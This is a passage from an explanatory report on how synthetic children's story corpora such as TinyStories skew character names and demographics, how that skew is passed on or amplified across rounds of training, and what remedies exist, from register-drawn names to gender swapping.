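The average penalty is smallest when every q_i equals p_i. With three names, A, B and C, at 50%, 30% and 20%, a student that matches the shares has an average penalty of 1.030, while one that exaggerates them to 57%, 28% and 15% has a penalty of 1.042. Training therefore pushes the student to copy the shares rather than exaggerate them. Students trained on TinyStories usually start from random weights, so the dataset is their only source of names. If post-training gave the generator a default name, its students will learn that name too, even without post-training.

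Sampling stories from the student at a temperature below 1 can exaggerate the skew after training. At a temperature of 0.7, each name's share becomes proportional to p^(1/0.7), so shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 57%, 28% and 15%. The stories are then more skewed than the corpus, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Two studies of the same student could therefore disagree about whether it amplifies the skew because they used different temperatures.

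Sharpening can also make a group appear less often if its names are more varied than another group's. Suppose half the characters in a corpus belong to one group and all have the same name, while the other half belong to a second group and have fifty names, each used for 1% of all characters. If a model learns these frequencies and samples names at a temperature of 0.7, the second group's share of characters falls from 50% to about 16%, because each of its names is rare.

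These calculations assume that every name is a single token. A post on the forum LessWrong, *shorter tokens are more likely*, shows what can happen when names are split, using five equally common names: Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn. If the tokeniser splits off the first letter, the model samples that letter first, with a probability of 20% for A and 40% each for B and C. At a temperature of 0.8, Alice's share falls to 17.4% and each of the other names rises to 20.7%. If the software considers only the two most likely tokens, Alice never appears.

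The post tests this on a small model trained with a tokeniser that always split off an initial "c". At common sampling settings, words starting with "c" rose from 4% of the output to 10%. The most common names in children's stories are usually single tokens, so the simple formula should work well for them. It is less reliable for rare names, which tokenisers tend to split into several tokens.

### How rare names disappear

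A temperature of exactly 1 avoids sharpening, but rare names can still drop out by chance. If a student gives a name to one story in 10,000, the probability that a new corpus of 10,000 stories doesn't contain it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The next student is trained only on the new corpus, which doesn't contain the name. It could still spell out the name by chance, since a neural network rarely gives any token a probability of zero, but this is very unlikely.

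A name that survives may appear two or three times in the new corpus, which makes it safer in the next round. If each story containing the name leads on average to one such story in the next corpus, the probability q_k that the name has gone by round *k* follows

q_(k+1) = e^(q_k − 1)

starting from zero. This gives 37% after one round, 53% after two and 73% after five. A corpus that began with 1,000 names of this kind would have lost about 730 of them.

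Chance has little effect on the shares of common names. In a corpus of 10,000 stories, a name with a true share of 50% will typically have a share between 49.5% and 50.5%. The effective number of names based on entropy will therefore fall sooner than the one based on Simpson's index, which mostly reflects the common names. A group whose names are all rare keeps its share on average, because its surviving names become more common, but it ends up with far fewer names.

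### Several rounds, with and without human text

Sharpening compounds if each student trains only on the previous student's stories. The table continues the example of three names at 50%, 30% and 20%, with every student generating stories at a temperature of 0.7. In the second version, half of each new corpus is human-written stories in which the names keep their original shares.

| Round | A, model text only | C, model text only | A, half human text | C, half human text |
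|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 15% | 57% | 15% |
| 2 | 66% | 10% | 62% | 13% |
| 3 | 77% | 5% | 65% | 11% |
| 4 | 88% | 2% | 67% | 10% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.4% | 68% | 10% |

Without human text, A's share rises to almost 100% in five rounds. Including human stories stops the sharpening from building up indefinitely, but A's share levels off at about 70% instead of returning to 50%.

Human text also gives rare names a way back. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, prove an exact rule for the number of rare examples in each round's training data when the amount of fresh human data is fixed. Leaving out a term for generated examples that have had noise added, the rule is

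K = Binomial(m, r) + Binomial(N − m, g)

where *N* is the size of the training set, *m* is the number of fresh real examples, *r* is the rare item's share of real data and *g* is its share of the model's output. For a name in one story in 10,000, with 5,000 fresh human stories in every corpus of 10,000, the first term alone gives the name a 39% chance of appearing in any round, even if the previous student had never seen it. By round five the name is missing from the training data with a probability of 42%, compared with 73% without human stories, and it can still return.

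Mixing in human-written text moves the student's name shares towards those of that text. If 9% of girls in a generated corpus have a certain name, and 1% do in a human-written corpus with as many girls, the share in the mixture is 5%. But if a developer keeps TinyStories as the fixed half instead of human text, later students will stay close to its share of Lilys, which prevents further drift but doesn't correct the skew.

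Developers can also keep all the earlier text and add to it. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the theory for a simpler case in which the data are numbers drawn from a bell curve. If each round's output replaces the previous data, the spread of the numbers shrinks to nothing. If all rounds accumulate, the variance settles on average at a fixed fraction of its starting value,

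sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where *n* is the number of samples added per round. With 200 samples this is 99.2%, so almost nothing is lost.

That protection depends on adding samples without favouring any kind. Qiao and colleagues prove that if each round keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the variance again shrinks to zero, even when the original data are kept. Their proof is about numbers, but a developer who kept only the generated stories most similar to a small set of English picture books could lose names in the same way.

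Low temperatures can also make accumulation less effective. In the three-name example, each new batch would have a larger share of A than the pool used to train the model that wrote it. If every batch were the same size as the original set, the original stories would make up a tenth of the pool after nine rounds. A's share would keep rising, though much more slowly than if each batch replaced the last.

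### What students of TinyStories have learned

The clearest evidence that repetition in a story corpus affects a student model's weights concerns stock phrases. Finke and colleagues trained two single-layer models of 8 million parameters, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories. The layer's design let them calculate from the weights alone how strongly any token promotes any other as the next one. They did this for about 10 million pairs of tokens in each model and studied the strongest pairs.

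In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the marker that opens a text to "once". The link from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th, and "ran to" and "decided to" were also in the top 100. In the sample of ten strong pairs listed for SimpleStories, "want to" is the only pair of whole words. The other nine join pieces of a single word, such as "anx" and "iety". This difference is consistent with the corpora, since "once upon a time" is far more common in TinyStories than in SimpleStories.

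Neither of Finke and colleagues' lists of ten pairs includes a name. Their method could measure how strongly "named" promotes Lily, Tim or any other single-token name, but they don't report this. In one of Eldan and Li's student models, a neuron responds strongly to the name of a newly introduced hero, such as Amy, Sue, Tim or a frog called Freddy. This suggests that the model learned where a hero's name belongs, but it doesn't show how often the model produces each name.

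A few published outputs include names. In *PaPaformer*, Tapaninaho (2025) tested a new architecture by training small models on TinyStories, some with added mathematics. Two versions of the model continued "there was a little" with "girl" 99.5% of the time and "boy" 0.5% of the time, always naming the girl Lily and the boy Timmy.

These figures are more extreme than the corpus seems to be. If the corpus's ratio of 2.9 to one between "a little girl named" and "a little boy named" also held after "there was a little", a model that reproduced the corpus's probabilities exactly would produce about 4.5 girls for every boy when sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Reaching 199 to one would take a temperature of about 0.2. In the corpus, "there was a little" may also introduce other characters, such as birds and cats, because it appears in 28% of the stories and the two phrases about children appear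 in at most 22%. Restrictive sampling or something the models learned could explain the difference.

A hobby project gives a different picture. VDC-team's *VDrontGPT50m-Storyteller* is a model with 50 million parameters, trained on general text as well as TinyStories. One of its two published samples, written at a temperature of 0.5, is about "a little boy named Tim". In a public collection of its stories, 50 of the first 100 begin with "Once upon a", and 37 of those have a child as the hero:

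| Hero | Stories | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Boy | 19 | Tim in all 19 |
| Girl | 18 | Lily 6, Sue 5, Amy 2, Lucy 2, Mia 2, Sally 1 |

If the model called 85% of such boys Tim, it would produce 19 Tims in a row only about once in 20 attempts, so the true share is probably higher. Girls and boys are almost equally common, unlike in Tapaninaho's results, but the girls' names are more varied.

All these names are also common in the vocabulary that appears to come from TinyStories, so inheritance is by far the most likely explanation. Nobody appears to have counted first names in both TinyStories and a large sample of a student's stories at a known temperature, so it is unclear whether the student uses the name Tim about as often as TinyStories does or more often.

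### Gender bias over five rounds of biographies

Researchers have measured bias over several rounds of training more thoroughly in biographies of adults. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small, pre-trained general-purpose model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and then on biographies it wrote itself, for five rounds.

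The model wrote the new biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, run at a temperature of 0.9, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so it wrote only about 52% of the text. In few-shot generation, it read three human-written examples and then wrote a complete biography for the same profession.

After each round, the model read human-written biographies that it had not trained on, and chose between the person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession *c*, let E_c be its accuracy for men minus its accuracy for women, in percentage points. The overall gender gap is

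√( (1/28) Σ E_c² )

which is 0 if the model is equally accurate for men and women in every profession. Squaring gives the most weight to the professions with the largest differences.

The researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 25%. In the main version of the experiment, the same model kept learning from one round to the next. A control kept training on the human biographies only:

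| Further rounds | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text only: gap | Human text only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

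Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model visibly degrades, and they call this fairness collapse. The first round fits that description, since the gap grew by 2.7 points with seeded generation while the MMLU score hardly changed.

Later rounds fit it less well. The largest rise in the seeded gap came in round four, when the MMLU score had already fallen by nearly seven points. With few-shot generation, the gap peaked in round two and then shrank almost to its starting value, while the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. Degradation may have reduced the gap, since a model that chose professions at random would be equally inaccurate for men and women. But degradation can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model's accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, and guessing would score only 50%.

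The researchers also cite improving perplexity as a sign that the model had not yet deteriorated. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and in the seeded version it fell from 16.1 to 10.6. But they calculated it on each round's own training data. Model-written text tends to be more predictable than human text, so perplexity could improve on this test while the model got worse at predicting real biographies. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that bias appeared before the model deteriorated.

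After four further rounds, the MMLU score of the control with only human text had fallen to 34.6, almost as low as the seeded version's 33.8. Most of the seeded version's loss of general knowledge therefore seems to come from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whether people or a model wrote them. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points in the control but reached 20.4 with seeded text, so the model-written text seems to have increased the bias.

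Two professions account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squares behind the seeded gap. When the alternative was "paralegal", the model recognised male attorneys 21 points more often than female ones at the start and 49 points more often by round five. When the alternative was "physician", it recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male ones at the start and 43 points more often by round five. If these two differences had not changed, the final gap would have been 15.6 instead of 19.4. Both changes follow stereotypes, but the results for some other professions look more like noise. For fashion and art models, the difference went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's in a single round.

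Other measures of bias also disagree. One test uses pairs of sentences in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The share of pairs where the model assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence started at 57.8%, rose briefly to 61.3%, and fell to 55.6% by the end of the seeded rounds. On another benchmark, which measures gender stereotypes, bias doubled over the same rounds.

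A second version of the experiment supports the researchers' claim better. It used the latest model only to write the next set of biographies, and restarted training from the same point each time, so damage to the weights could not build up. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text, up more than a third in both cases. MMLU fell by only three to five points.

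The results show bias amplification in most of the settings, but bias didn't always rise steadily before collapse. They concern how well a model recognises the professions of men and women. Proskurina and colleagues didn't measure how often each gender appeared in the generated biographies or which names recurred, which are the figures that matter most for a story corpus.

### Mixing biased text into human text

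Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied "bias inheritance", a term they use to include amplification, by varying how much of the training text came from a model. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote text from prompts designed to introduce particular biases and was then trained on a mixture of that text and human data. One prompt described a man and a woman in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one", while a neutral prompt didn't mention gender.

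Model-written text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training set. The full training set for gender bias had 3,600 biographies, so 5% was about 180. The full set for cultural bias had 2,833 answers to survey questions about values and public life.

At every share of synthetic text above zero, the model became better at recognising men's professions from their biographies and worse at recognising women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, usually with a larger increase for men. With the neutral prompt, Llama had written more biographies of women than men in every profession except architect, so these changes were not simply an effect of seeing more men. Counting the characters in a training corpus may therefore not predict which group a student model will treat better, at least when the student has already learned from other text.

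In the study's one test with stories, Li and colleagues asked the model for a story about a character with an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish name, then measured how many of the adjectives from a fixed list were negative. After training on the mixed survey answers, negative adjectives became less common in stories about characters with Spanish names, but noticeably more common for Arabic names when the model-written share was 20% or 50%. The added training text included no stories, so bias from one kind of text seems able to spread to another. The stories were not specifically for children.

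When six other models were trained on biographies that were half model-written, the direction of the change depended on the model. Recommended salaries shifted in favor of men in four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, as they had with Llama, but in favor of women in GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training made GPT-4o-mini more sensitive to gender bias and that the new data strengthened this tendency, but they didn't test that explanation. Larger Qwen3 models generally had larger salary gaps.

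The differences grew over several rounds, even though the team added new human biographies each time and only half the mixture was model-written. Llama's salary recommendations rose for men and fell for women, and its accuracy on biographies eventually fell for both. This is consistent with the three-name example, in which using human text for half the mixture slowed the growth of A's share but didn't return it to its original level.

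Li and colleagues also tested three ways to reduce the effect during training:

| Method | What it does | Where it helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Adds a sentence saying that the text may contain bias | Classifying biographies by profession |
| Masking | Replaces names and words for groups with a placeholder, and "he" or "she" with "they" | Small shares of model-written text, around 5%, and openly stated comparisons between groups |
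| Extra penalty | Penalises differences between the averages of human and model-written text in the model's internal representations | Recommending salaries and choosing candidates |

None of the three methods worked in every case. The warning did little on complicated tasks or against cultural bias, and masking was the weakest overall on gender. The extra penalty performed best on salaries and hiring, but it didn't fully undo some kinds of bias when half the text was model-written. None did well on cultural bias when the prompt told the model which culture it was answering for.

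The methods would also need changes for a story corpus. If a developer masked every name, the student would have no names to learn. The extra penalty compares only averages, and two sets of stories can have similar averages even if one has far fewer names. A warning would not change each name's share of the training text. Li and colleagues also tested it on models that could already follow instructions, unlike a small student trained only on children's stories.

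### When a group survives but becomes less varied

A group can keep its share of a corpus even as its most typical examples become rarer. Zhang and colleagues showed this with small pictures of clothes and bags. Each round's training set had 128 pictures. Some were new real pictures and the previous model generated the rest, and the researchers added noise to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

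The noise changed some pictures of other items enough that the classifier labeled them as bags, and it made some typical bags less typical. Because of the first effect, counting the bags alone did not reveal the second.

Something similar could happen with names, though nobody appears to have tested it. Suppose 15% of the characters in every round have names that a register classes as Hispanic. In the first corpus they include Ximena, Joaquín and Guadalupe, but by the sixth nearly all are called Maria. The representation ratio would be the same in both corpora, but the effective number of names within that group would fall almost to one.

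## Ways to make a story corpus less skewed

Developers can keep names such as Ximena and Joaquín in a corpus by having a program pick names from a birth register and put them in the prompts, instead of letting the model choose. The TinyStories program chose nouns and verbs for its prompts in a similar way. Developers can also choose names after the story is written, swap girls and boys, ask the model for balance, or use several models.

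### Drawing names from a register

The prompt should give one name per character, not a list to choose from. Finke and colleagues supplied a list for SimpleStories, and Mia, Leo and Samuel still recurred. The prompt also has to name friends and siblings, or the generator will give them its default names.

Before drawing any names, the developer has to decide which population the corpus should match. Suppose a country has five ethnic groups, and the developer wants 100,000 stories with one human hero each. With invented shares, three possible targets are:

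| Group | National shares | Equal shares | Shares among expected readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| D | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| E | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that 50 random stories have no hero from E | 36% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

National shares make the stories resemble the country, but a child from group E could easily hear 50 of them without meeting a hero from that group. Equal shares solve this, but they depend on how the developer defines the groups. Splitting E into two groups would raise its combined share from 20% to 33%. Readers' shares suit a publisher that knows its audience, but a public dataset may have no particular audience.

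In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) chose equal shares for four groups to make under-represented groups more visible. They counted Middle Eastern characters as Asian, so Iranian and Korean characters share the same quarter of the stories. No calculation can settle which target is right, so a developer should publish the weights and the reason for them.

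The rest of the design could work like this:

1. **Set quotas.** Half of each group's heroes are girls and half are boys, which makes ten types of hero.
2. **Cross each type with the plot.** With four roles (solving the problem, helping a friend, needing help, causing the trouble), 25 settings and 10 lessons, there are 1,000 combinations. Equal shares give every type ten stories per combination. National shares give girls from group A 30 stories per combination and girls from group E one.
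3. **Draw the names.** The program takes 200 names per type from the register and uses them equally often.
4. **Generate and check.** If the story lacks the assigned name, the program requests another for the same combination, so that failures don't use up a group's quota.
5. **Audit the output.** The audit counts every character, not just the heroes, and compares how the stories describe each group in the same roles and settings.

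Crossing groups with plots prevents the prompts from tying a group to one plot, as when Maria was almost always the struggling student. The random draws that Halder and Mukherjee use also break such links on average. But even their minimum pool sizes allow three million combinations, far more than their corpus could cover, so exact quotas are safer for small groups. Animal heroes need their own quotas for females and males. Leaving animals without a gender doesn't add the missing females, and Finkley and colleagues recommend distributing genders more equally instead.

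The effective number of hero names would be 2,000 with equal shares. With national shares it would be about 960 by the Simpson measure, because group A's 400 names would cover 60% of the heroes. Both are far above the figure of about 14 for ordinary generated fiction. Using names as often as parents do would be more realistic but more repetitive, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open how much repetition is desirable.

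The program can store the group it assigns to each hero, so the audit doesn't have to guess the group from the name. But listeners can't see that label, and if a girl from group E is called Sarah, they may not recognize her group. Using only distinctive names for the group would make it recognizable, but would also suggest that none of its families choose common names.

The choice of target also affects how small a difference the audit can detect. If stories call about 30% of heroes brave, an audit with equal shares could detect a difference of about one percentage point between two groups. With national shares, the difference between groups A and E would have to be about two points to be detected, because E would have only 2,000 heroes.

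This design controls the prompt, but the name in the prompt can still influence details the model adds, such as the family's wealth, the food or the hero's personality. Nobody appears to have tested a full design of this kind on children's stories.

### Choosing the name after the story is written

Adding names after a story is written keeps them from influencing the plot. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write general fiction with a placeholder for each character and add the names in a second step. When the models filled in the placeholders themselves, Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models.

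Their best method asks the model for five sets of names that would suit the finished story, with a probability for each set. A program then scores every name by its share of the model's ordinary output or of the current run, whichever is larger. If p_i is the stated probability of set *i* and s_i is the sum of its scores, the program picks that set with a probability proportional to

p_i · exp(−λ s_i)

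where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives Elara a probability of 60% and Nadia 20%, and their scores are 0.18 and 0. Without a penalty, the odds are three to one in favour of Elara. With λ at 10, they are two to one in favour of Nadia. A strict version rejects any set with a name whose score is 2% or more, unless all five sets have one.

| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Share of names in an American register, English stories |
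|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 52.2% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Reviewer model that requests changes | 1.0% | 37.7% |
| Five sets, no penalty | 0.8% | 42.7% |
| Five sets, strict version | 0.4% | 43.7% |

The ban led models to repeat new names, such as Hemlock, which Gemma used 44 times, but it still reduced shared names by more than three-quarters. The bigger drawback was that most of the replacements were names that few or no American parents use.

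Most of the improvement from the best method came from asking for five sets, before any penalty was applied. The 0.4% figure is based on full names, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne count as different names. Young children's stories usually introduce people by first name alone, and by that measure the figure is 1.0%, about the same as for the reviewer model. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt. It also takes its names from the model's own suggestions, so a corpus could pass the test with hundreds of English names and no others. Filling the placeholders from a register would also control which groups the names come from, without a second request to the model.

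A developer can also write a program to rename the characters in an existing corpus such as TinyStories. Replacing Lily with another girl's name leaves the pronouns correct, but the program has to recognise "Lily's", treat Tim and Timmy as the same boy, and leave "lily" unchanged where it means the flower. If the program picks the new names at random, they will have no connection with the characters' roles.

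Changing a character's name leaves the rest of the story the same. If a girl decorates her bedroom while her mother comforts her, renaming the girl Amina doesn't change what either of them does. If a story puts Omar in a desert with a camel and an old carpet, renaming him Leo removes the sign of his ethnicity but leaves the desert, camel and carpet in place.

### Swapping girls and boys

Changing a character's gender requires changing gendered words as well as the name. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies every text in the corpus, swaps the gendered words in the copy and adds the copy to the corpus. In an example from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), a mother of two who works as a software engineer becomes a father of two with the same job. If every story has an accurately swapped copy, girls and boys appear equally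 often in every role.

This doubles the corpus and makes almost every word count an even number. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, instead swap each document with a probability of one half and keep only one version. If a fraction *g* of the children who decorate are girls, the expected fraction afterwards is

½g + ½(1 − g) = ½

whatever *g* was at the start.

According to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), some methods skip any text that contains a name, which would exclude most of a story corpus. Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead pair 2,500 girls' names with 2,500 boys' names from the American birth register, matching them by how common they are and how strongly they belong to one gender. Matching by gender avoids pairs like Taylor and John, which would turn a boy called Taylor into a John with female pronouns.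 If a common name like James were paired with a rare one like Sybil, nearly every Sybil in the corpus would be in a story written about a James.

Fixed pairs don't reduce repetition much, because Lily and the name paired with it split Lily's old stories between them. The matching also ignores ethnicity, so a swap may change a character's apparent ethnic group. The researchers tested the method on news and Wikipedia by measuring how closely numerical representations of words followed gender stereotypes. The average score fell from 1.60 to 0.95, where 0 means no association. The best result without name swapping was 1.39.

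Pronouns are a common source of mistakes when a program swaps characters' genders. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so the program has to work out which "her" is possessive. Kinship terms can be harder. Hindi has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, so the right word for an uncle depends on whether the parent's gender has changed too. In languages with grammatical gender, verbs and adjectives may also have to change.

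Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, tested three ways of swapping gender in fairy tales: a fixed dictionary, a full rewrite by GPT-3.5, and a dictionary that GPT-3.5 extended as new words came up. One of the researchers rated 50 samples from each of the two GPT-3.5 methods. The rewrites scored 4.08 out of 5 for swap quality, and the extended dictionary 4.64. The rewrites often left "father" unchanged and treated pink and blue as a gendered pair. In one case, a man who went to battle was replaced by a woman who stayed away from the war. The extended dictionary kept closer to the plot but made more grammatical mistakes, and once turned part of "didn't" into "dida".

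One gender-swapping method left names unchanged, partly because a name's gender varies between cultures and partly to weaken the link between name and gender. Cinderella could therefore be "he". This may be useful for testing story comprehension, but a small student model trained on such stories would learn unusual pairings of names and pronouns.

Even a perfect swap adds no new plots. If a princess waits in a tower for a prince, the copy has a prince waiting for a princess. Waiting is then no longer tied to girls, but both stories still have someone waiting to be rescued.

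### Asking the generator for balance

A general request for originality does little. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid clichéd names, repetition rose slightly in 13 of them, though the average change could be due to chance.

Dimgba and colleagues asked for specific proportions and then gave the models an account of their own bias. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo to write stories about meeting workers in 25 occupational groups, such as healthcare and sales. These were not children's stories, and most were only one to three sentences long. Each request was for 24 stories, and there were three versions:

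1. The plain prompt asked for characters with an ethnicity and a gender.
2. The balanced prompt also asked for "equal and balanced" proportions of both.
3. For the third version, the researchers counted the characters from the plain prompt, showed the model the result and asked it to explain the imbalance. They then repeated the request for balance with that explanation added.

The target was half women and half men, with a quarter of the characters from each of the four ethnic groups. On gender, the table shows the percentage of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men:

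| Model | Plain | Balanced | Balanced with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The explanation helped only Claude. There was little bias to remove, since women already made up 51.5% of the characters with the plain prompt.

The distribution of ethnicities improved more. For GPT-4 Turbo, half the sum of the absolute differences between actual and target shares, the measure Gao and Kreiss used for pronouns, fell from 23.5 to 20.3 points. Llama's ratios of actual to target share for the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 with the balanced prompt and from 0.85 to 1.3 with the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo's range hardly changed, from 0.65–2.0 to 0.63–1.8.

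The explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because the third prompt also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the second did not, and that phrase alone could have improved the combined figures. The explanations also varied in usefulness. Claude's sample explanation includes the point that White and Asian managers are common in Western media, while GPT-4 Turbo's contains praise for its own diversity and no mention of a problem to correct.

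Stories can also have balanced demographics and still contain stereotyped details. In the printed samples from Llama, a Mexican baker makes croissants before the intervention. Afterwards, a Mexican-American baker makes empanadas, a Nigerian caterer serves jollof rice and the owner of an Indian-inspired food truck sells tikka masala. A few samples can't establish a trend, but the method sets targets only for who appears, not how they are portrayed.

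This approach would also be hard to use for a large corpus. The balance applies only within a batch, as does the variety that the SimpleStories prompt asks for. The researchers classified characters by hand and had to question the models carefully to get more than superficial explanations. A program with quotas would produce the requested proportions more reliably and with less work.

### Several generators or human-written openings

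Using several generators reduces repetition only if their favourite names differ. Let *S* be the chance that two characters from one generator share a name, and *C* the chance for two characters from different generators. If *M* generators contribute equally and have the same *S* and *C*, the chance for the whole corpus is

(S + (M − 1)C) / M

With four generators, an *S* of 7% and no overlap, this is 1.75%. If *C* is 2%, it is 3.25%. Even with no overlap, it would take about 18 generators to match the 0.4% that Mozo Quesada and colleagues reached with one model at a time.

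The four models that Hamilton and Mimno studied had largely different most common names, so mixing their stories would make the names in a corpus less skewed. It would do less to vary the stories themselves, because all four models often wrote about lighthouses, and 98% of the stories contained at least one of the same 61 words. Mixing also can't remove a demographic skew that all the models share. For example, if at most a fifth of each model's gendered animals are female, the same will be true of any mixture of their stories.

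Giving models outside material can make their stories more varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models pictures of things to include, usually five, and the stories were less alike than those written without them. In four of five model families, names also repeated less when the models saw the pictures than when the same things were listed in words.

Human-written openings could supply names and characters directly, but they bring their writers' biases. Openings from popular picture books would have a larger share of female animals than the generators produce, though about two-thirds of the animals would still be male. Human-written openings also don't guarantee that the rest of the text is fair. In the biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, the gender gap grew even though every generated text began with human writing.

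### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Tested on | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register names in the prompt | No known test of the full design | Very low | Names can still prompt stereotypes |
| Tracked names after writing | General fiction from 20 models | 3.3 times the tokens | Doesn't control which groups appear |
| Renaming a finished corpus | No known test on generated children's stories | Very low | Plots and settings stay the same |
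| Gender-swapped text | Fairy tales and other human writing | Low with a dictionary | Language errors and no new plots |
| Request for balance with explanation | Very short stories about jobs | Counting and questioning for each topic | Inconsistent results on gender |
| Several generators | No known test as a remedy | Low | Shared biases remain |

For a new corpus, combining register names with crossed prompts is the most promising approach, mainly because the developer sets the proportions directly. For an existing corpus, renaming characters takes little effort, and swapping gender in half the stories would address a problem that renaming can't. Both recommendations rest more on how the methods work than on trials with children's stories.

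Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran the closest experiment on whether a corrected corpus produces a less skewed student model, in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained small models from scratch on a human-written collection that includes children's books, subtitles and speech to children. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the collection 59% larger. The model trained on this larger collection was clearly less biased than one trained on the original text. Its language skills developed more slowly but nearly caught up.

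A control with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences had only slightly less bias than the original, so the benefit came mostly from the swaps. Another version, which used a language model to change references to gender and race at random, reduced bias further and slightly improved language skills.

This is good evidence that correcting training text can reduce bias in a model trained only on that text. But these models fill in missing words rather than write stories, and the researchers measured bias with pairs and sets of short sentences. Such tests have been poor guides to bias in longer texts. Chance and colleagues trained models on swapped fairy tales, but they measured how well the models answered questions about the stories, and the scores changed by less than a point. The closest result for names comes from the Arabic student model whose internal features favoured English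 names less after extra training on new Arabic stories.

Nobody appears to have trained one student model on a corpus of generated children's stories and another on a corrected version, then counted the names and roles in each model's stories. Training the two models would take little compute, since Finke and colleagues' largest SimpleStories model, with 35 million parameters, trains in 12 hours or less on a single graphics card.
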